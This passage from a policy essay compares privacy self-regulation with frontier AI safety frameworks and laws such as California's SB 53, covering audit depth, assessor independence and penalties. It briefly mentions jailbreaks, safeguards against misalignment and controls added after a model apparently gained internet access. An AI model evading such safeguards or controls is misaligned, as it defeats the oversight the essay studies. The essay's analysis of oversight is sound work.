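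California instead made companies' own safety commitments legally binding. Under SB 53, a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. It must also publish a safety report by the day it releases a new frontier model, so a report three weeks late could now break the law. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise serious concerns. The fine is small, since $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the full duties cover.

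In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. A law that enforces whatever a company has written gives the company a reason to write less, or to write vaguely.

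Companies can also separate what they promise from what the law can enforce. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. The company's wider practices, including some that go beyond the law, are still based on a different document, its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic likewise covers California's SB 53 in a separate compliance document. The more ambitious promises may therefore stay voluntary.

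The law did lead OpenAI to restore a risk it had dropped. OpenAI removed manipulation from its voluntary framework, but 13 months later its *Frontier Governance Framework* covered the four risks that the EU code names: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. This is evidence only about what a document says, but the change is hard to explain without the EU code.

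New York's RAISE Act will add a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new state office to oversee developers. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor, and SB 53 has no equivalent. In the United States, a company must publish its framework and follow it, but whether it has to withhold a model it finds too dangerous still depends mainly on what it chose to write in that framework.

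## Which lessons carry over to AI safety commitments, and which do not?

The privacy lesson that carries over best to frontier AI is that somebody outside the company has to test its claims. The lesson about penalties carries over less well, because one AI company seems to have changed its conduct without them. Judging a programme by whether harm fell hardly carries over, because the catastrophes that AI companies' frameworks are meant to prevent have not happened.

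### Comparing the rules

The table compares two privacy arrangements with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is stricter than most AI frameworks about outside review. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Only Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to hiring outsiders to check whether they followed them.

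| | Hong Kong's 2014 pledge | Facebook under its 2012 FTC order | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The regulator wrote a guide, and each organisation wrote its own policies | The FTC set a general duty, and Facebook chose the criteria | Anthropic |
| Who checks? | Nobody regularly | PwC, which Facebook chose and paid | Anthropic's staff, a yearly outside reviewer of procedure and, in some cases, an outside reviewer of its Risk Report |
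| What can the checker see? | In the 2018 survey, whatever the organisation sent | Managers' assertions and the evidence for them | For a Risk Report, a nearly complete copy |
| What does the public see? | The signatories and combined survey results | Redacted assessments | The policy, a log of changes, redacted Risk Reports and any outside review of them |
| Who can punish a lapse? | Nobody, unless the lapse also broke the privacy law | The FTC, through the courts | Nobody, unless the lapse also breaks a law |
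| Can the company change the promise? | Yes | Not the order, but it could change the criteria | Yes, with its board's approval |

All three companies or groups had a large say in their own standards. But a Hong Kong insurer also had to obey a privacy law written by others, and for years AI safety had no equivalent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes a closed loop in which AI companies define safety, test themselves against their definition and interpret the results. The paper also claims that no institution can make a company delay or withdraw a model. That was no longer true in Europe by August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to restrict a model's sale, but the voluntary commitments still give no institution such power.

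Anthropic's reviewers should be more independent than PwC was. According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, PwC needed only a "reasonable basis" for its conclusions, and in practice written policies often counted as evidence. An outside reviewer of Anthropic's Risk Report has 30 days to comment and may publish criticism of the company's conduct. But the reviewer gets the report and some answers to follow-up questions, and the policy gives no right to rerun the tests it describes.

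Facebook's second order makes the chief executive more personally responsible than Anthropic's policy does. It requires Mark Zuckerberg to certify every quarter that the company is complying, according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. Anthropic's chief executive approves each Risk Report but does not have to certify anything to a regulator under the policy.

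Anthropic can easily change its promises. Its board must approve a new version after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish the changes by the day they take effect. The FTC's privacy order against Meta is harder to change, and the agency has been trying to tighten it since 2023.

### One framework, two reviews

Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework would keep the risk low enough. Compliance reviews also vary in depth, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest, an outside team typically spends a few weeks on one AI system and believes most of what the company tells it. At the second, the team spends months, reruns some of the company's tests and reads its internal records.

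Suppose a developer's framework contains four promises:

1. Before releasing a model, the developer will give it 100 hacking tasks. A model that solves 20 or more counts as dangerous.
2. It will not release a dangerous model without a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking.
3. No more than 50 employees will be able to copy the model's weights.
4. A safety officer will approve each release in advance.

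The developer releases a model and signs a statement that it kept all four promises. One team reviews the statement by reading its supporting documents and interviewing the safety officer. Another team tests the model and examines the records directly.

| Promise | What the first team finds | What the second team finds |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking test | A test report showing 12 tasks solved | About 34 tasks solved when it reruns the test |
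| Filter | No filter, and no need for one at 12 tasks | No filter, although the model counts as dangerous |
| Access to weights | A written policy with a limit of 50 people | Computer records showing that 140 people have access |
| Approval | A signed form | A form that the officer signed two days after the launch |

The first team reports that the developer complied, and the second reports that it broke all four promises.

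The difference between 12 tasks and 34 could arise without any dishonesty. Suppose the model always solves eight of the tasks, solves each of another 40 about one time in ten, and never solves the rest. The developer's staff gave it one try at each task, so it solved the eight and about four of the 40. The second team gave it ten tries at each. The chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so it solved the eight and about 26 of the 40.

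Real hackers can usually try more than once, so the second test is more realistic. Anthropic made a similar mistake in some of its 2024 tests, which left out "best-of-N" (giving a model several attempts and keeping the best one). The developer could still object that its framework never specified the number of tries, then settle the argument in its own favour by adding "one try" to the next version.

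A review that covers only procedure, such as the one Anthropic commissions each year, would probably catch a late signature but could easily miss a weak test.

The second team too could miss a training run that managers had hidden, an ability that neither side knew how to draw out, or a stronger model that only the developer's staff use, if nobody mentions it. Because this is a compliance review, the team also has no reason to ask whether 20 tasks is a sensible limit.

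Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a first-level review costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level review $1 million or more. California's maximum fine for a violation is also $1 million, so a company considering only money would have little reason to buy the deeper review just to avoid one fine. Catching most deliberate concealment would take years of continuous access. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought this might become feasible in early 2027 if companies and funders soon invested heavily in it.

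### Do promises without penalties produce only paperwork?

People who think the lessons carry over could argue that AI companies' frameworks will produce documents without changing the models, because, like Hong Kong's pledge and Canada's guide, they carry no penalties of their own. The pledge and the guide led to policies and privacy officers, but there was little sign that decisions changed.

The privacy evidence supports only a weaker version of this claim. Nobody measured whether the Hong Kong pledge changed decisions, so we don't know whether it failed. The best evidence of failure comes from the chemical industry, where members of a programme without sanctions cut their pollution no faster than other companies.

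Some evidence from inside Anthropic supports the other side. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, when users want help with chemical or biological weapons. This took cooperation from many teams with other priorities. Engineers had to build filters into live products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners who sold the models on other platforms had to run the same filters. Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal, only some teams would have cared about this and the protection would have been weak.

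No regulator was threatening to fine Anthropic over these filters. Karnofsky thinks a company works hard to meet a public goal because missing it would be embarrassing, annoy senior managers and affect performance reviews.

This is evidence that the policy changed a product, and most privacy programmes lack evidence that strong. But Karnofsky led the rewrite of the policy and has nothing to compare Anthropic with. Karnofsky was also unsure that the filters deserved so much effort, and worried that the policy's focus on protecting model weights had drawn attention away from ordinary security work.

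Embarrassment also won't change behaviour at every company. Karnofsky accepts that these policies mostly depend on a company having some people who take them seriously. Bamberger and Mulligan likewise found influential privacy officers at companies they had picked as leaders. The paperwork argument therefore probably holds for AI companies whose managers don't care much about safety, which are the companies that most need a framework to work.

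AI frameworks also now carry some penalties, since California can fine a company for breaking its own published framework. But enforcement there has a familiar weakness. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) objects that companies must describe their safety measures but need not prove that they work. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first team in the example would not have raised those suspicions.

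### Would it help if companies did not choose their own assessors?

PwC, which Facebook chose and paid, missed problems that Facebook had overlooked. AI companies also choose their reviewers, so those reviewers seem likely to miss problems that the companies overlook.

But Facebook also chose Protiviti, with the government's approval, and Protiviti found serious gaps, probably because it had to test the evidence itself. Corporate Compliance Insights' *You Settled With FTC, Now Comes Consent Decree* describes independent testing as a regular feature of FTC orders. So an assessor that the company chooses can still find serious problems if it has to test the evidence itself.

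Payments from a company can still make its assessor less willing to look for problems. Brundage and colleagues cite Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a harsh audit would have put both fees at risk.

Brundage and colleagues also describe what went wrong at Boeing, where the regulator had full legal powers but let the company do much of the checking. Boeing certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX aircraft itself. In an internal survey, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported "undue pressure" from managers. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

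AI safety has a conflict of interest that privacy did not. Many of the people qualified to review Anthropic's work belong to the same small community as its employees. Karnofsky notes that those employees could also be a major source of donations to the non-profits that might do the reviewing. Anthropic therefore bars reviewers who have close personal relationships with its staff or a financial interest in the company, but it still picks the reviewers, with the trust's approval.

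Homewood and colleagues suggest three packages for companies, and the cheapest resembles what failed at Facebook. One of the four biggest accounting firms, which include PwC, would read public documents and organisation charts and compare them with the framework as written. Any problems it found would not delay a launch. The middle package adds staff interviews, a firm that specialises in testing AI models, and a delay to some launches until the company complies in key areas. It is much more likely to work, partly because accountants can trace a signature but would probably not notice that a model had been given only one try at a test.

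### Should somebody check again after the scandal?

Companies tend to make their most generous promises when public attention is high. If they relax once attention fades, a check a year later matters more than the announcement. The short-lived fall in the number of outside vendors on European websites after the GDPR took effect fits this pattern, though it isn't conclusive.

This argument has little bearing on the White House promises of 2023, which did not follow a disaster, but it does apply to the controls OpenAI introduced in autumn 2026 after a model gained internet access. In late 2027, those controls will be a better test of OpenAI's intentions than they were when the company announced them.

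The FTC's two-year interval between assessments would be far too long for AI. Anthropic used eight successive versions of its policy between October 2024 and October 2026, so an assessor would first have to work out which promise applied on which day. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model can make a review misleading within days or weeks. They want each review to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one stops being true.

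### How AI safety differs from privacy

The first difference favours AI regulators. Only about five to eight companies fall under the full duties of California's law, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, whereas Europe's privacy regulators had millions of businesses to supervise. Reviewing eight AI companies at $1 million each would cost about $8 million, a small fraction of the European regulators' combined budgets. AI regulators therefore have much less reason to rely on what companies report about themselves for lack of money, though qualified reviewers may be harder to find. With so few companies to review, reviewers would also depend on a handful of clients, as Arthur Andersen did.

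**Repeatable tests.** A second team can give the same AI model the same 100 tasks if the company provides access, whereas nobody can rerun the meeting at which a grocery chain decided to keep tracking its customers. But Brundage and colleagues report that outside testers seldom get more than a few weeks of access, and often only days. Companies have also changed models mid-test, or switched to weaker versions without notice when their systems were busy. A test shows only the worst behaviour that the testers found, so finding no problem is less informative than finding one.

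**Catastrophic harm.** Privacy regulators often learned from failures, as the FTC did with Facebook. That is a poor way to learn about AI that could help someone build a biological weapon, because a fine afterwards would not undo the harm. Success is also hard to measure, because a year would probably pass without a catastrophe even under a bad safety framework.

Even the danger is uncertain. More than nine months after Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a large randomised trial.

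Aviation and nuclear power deal with rare disasters partly by studying near misses, and an AI regulator could do the same. California lawmakers instead amended an AI bill to limit some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The same round of changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

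AI companies employ many people who understand and worry about the risks. Anthropic promises to show its full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees and to protect those who report breaches of the policy. This is an advantage over the technology companies that Waldman studied.

But employees also have a lot to lose. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in 2024 warned that soaring company valuations could make it harder for staff to speak up. David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, told the committee that "Voluntary self-regulation is a myth", as MLex reported. Rivals may help by exposing each other's lapses, but they also create pressure to hurry. Karnofsky believes some would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity.

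Anthropic published the first AI safety framework in September 2023, and California made such frameworks compulsory 28 months later. The GDPR took much longer, but AI models changed so much in those 28 months that a law that specified particular tests in 2023 would probably have been out of date before it took effect.

### Can voluntary promises prepare the way for law?

Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, argues that voluntary commitments can lead to regulation. Lawmakers need evidence that a safety practice is workable before they require it of everyone, and companies that adopt it voluntarily provide that evidence. Wildeford cites early aviation as a precedent. Karnofsky agrees, and has found that policymakers care enormously about whether a safety measure would slow the industry down.

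The evidence that voluntary commitments can shape later law is stronger for AI than for privacy. Most voluntary privacy programmes came too late to have shaped the GDPR, whereas GovAI traces the AI laws in California, New York and the EU partly to the companies' frameworks. But Karnofsky concedes that legislators mainly adopted the duty to have a framework. They have not come close to requiring ambitious safeguards, or a pause when a model is too dangerous.

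Anthropic (2025) backed California's bill with a related argument, that without a law companies would face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. In December 2025 it added that the law would ensure companies could not quietly abandon their commitments. Two months later it openly dropped its own promise to pause. The law did not prevent this, because Anthropic keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy.

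Binding promises could also make companies more cautious about what they promise, or less honest about whether they have reached a limit. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold could have forced the company to stop work while its rivals continued. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed it, but doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. The same problem came up in Meta's dispute with the FTC.

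This objection is strong if a company decides when its own penalty applies, but much weaker if somebody else decides. Anthropic accepts in its own policy that the best system would probably have third parties judge whether a developer's case for safety is good enough. A duty to run tests and publish the results also creates less pressure than a duty to stop, because reporting a bad result is less of a burden than stopping.

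Critics put more weight on trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, TheZvi asks how far Anthropic broke its word by abandoning earlier commitments. GovAI found the promise had been weaker than it appeared, because a footnote had long allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a rival was about to build an equally dangerous model without them. But Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firm. Facebook's 2009 promise to monitor apps also turned out to be weaker than it sounded.

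### Writers who have drawn lessons from privacy

Some people who have worked on privacy programmes see them as a model. Divya Sridhar, of the self-regulation body BBB National Programs, describes privacy as a field where accountability programmes "flourish". There are certainly many of them, but that does not show that they work. In *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, BBB National Programs takes a more demanding position and calls for independent bodies that stand between companies and the law. It runs such bodies itself, so it would benefit from the idea.

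*Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms*, by NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and technology policy, calls law enforcement "an essential companion to self-regulation" and recommends making some AI accountability measures compulsory, depending on risk. EPIC's *Assessing the Assessments* (2025) proposes adding independent assessors, reviews before launch, routine submission to regulators and public access. The first Facebook order lacked most of these.

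Other critics doubt that better checks are enough. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies use privacy and safety technologies to steer regulation towards standards that industry controls. *Against AI Half Measures*, written partly by privacy scholars, objects that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether some AI systems should exist. A compliance review can't answer that question, however thorough it is. In the hacking example, even the second team assumed that the developer could release the model once it had a filter.

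Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI* calls compulsory impact assessments among the worst options available to lawmakers. The privacy record gives this view some support, since many companies completed assessments that may have changed nothing. But the assessment of Microsoft Office did change the product, probably because a large customer had commissioned it.
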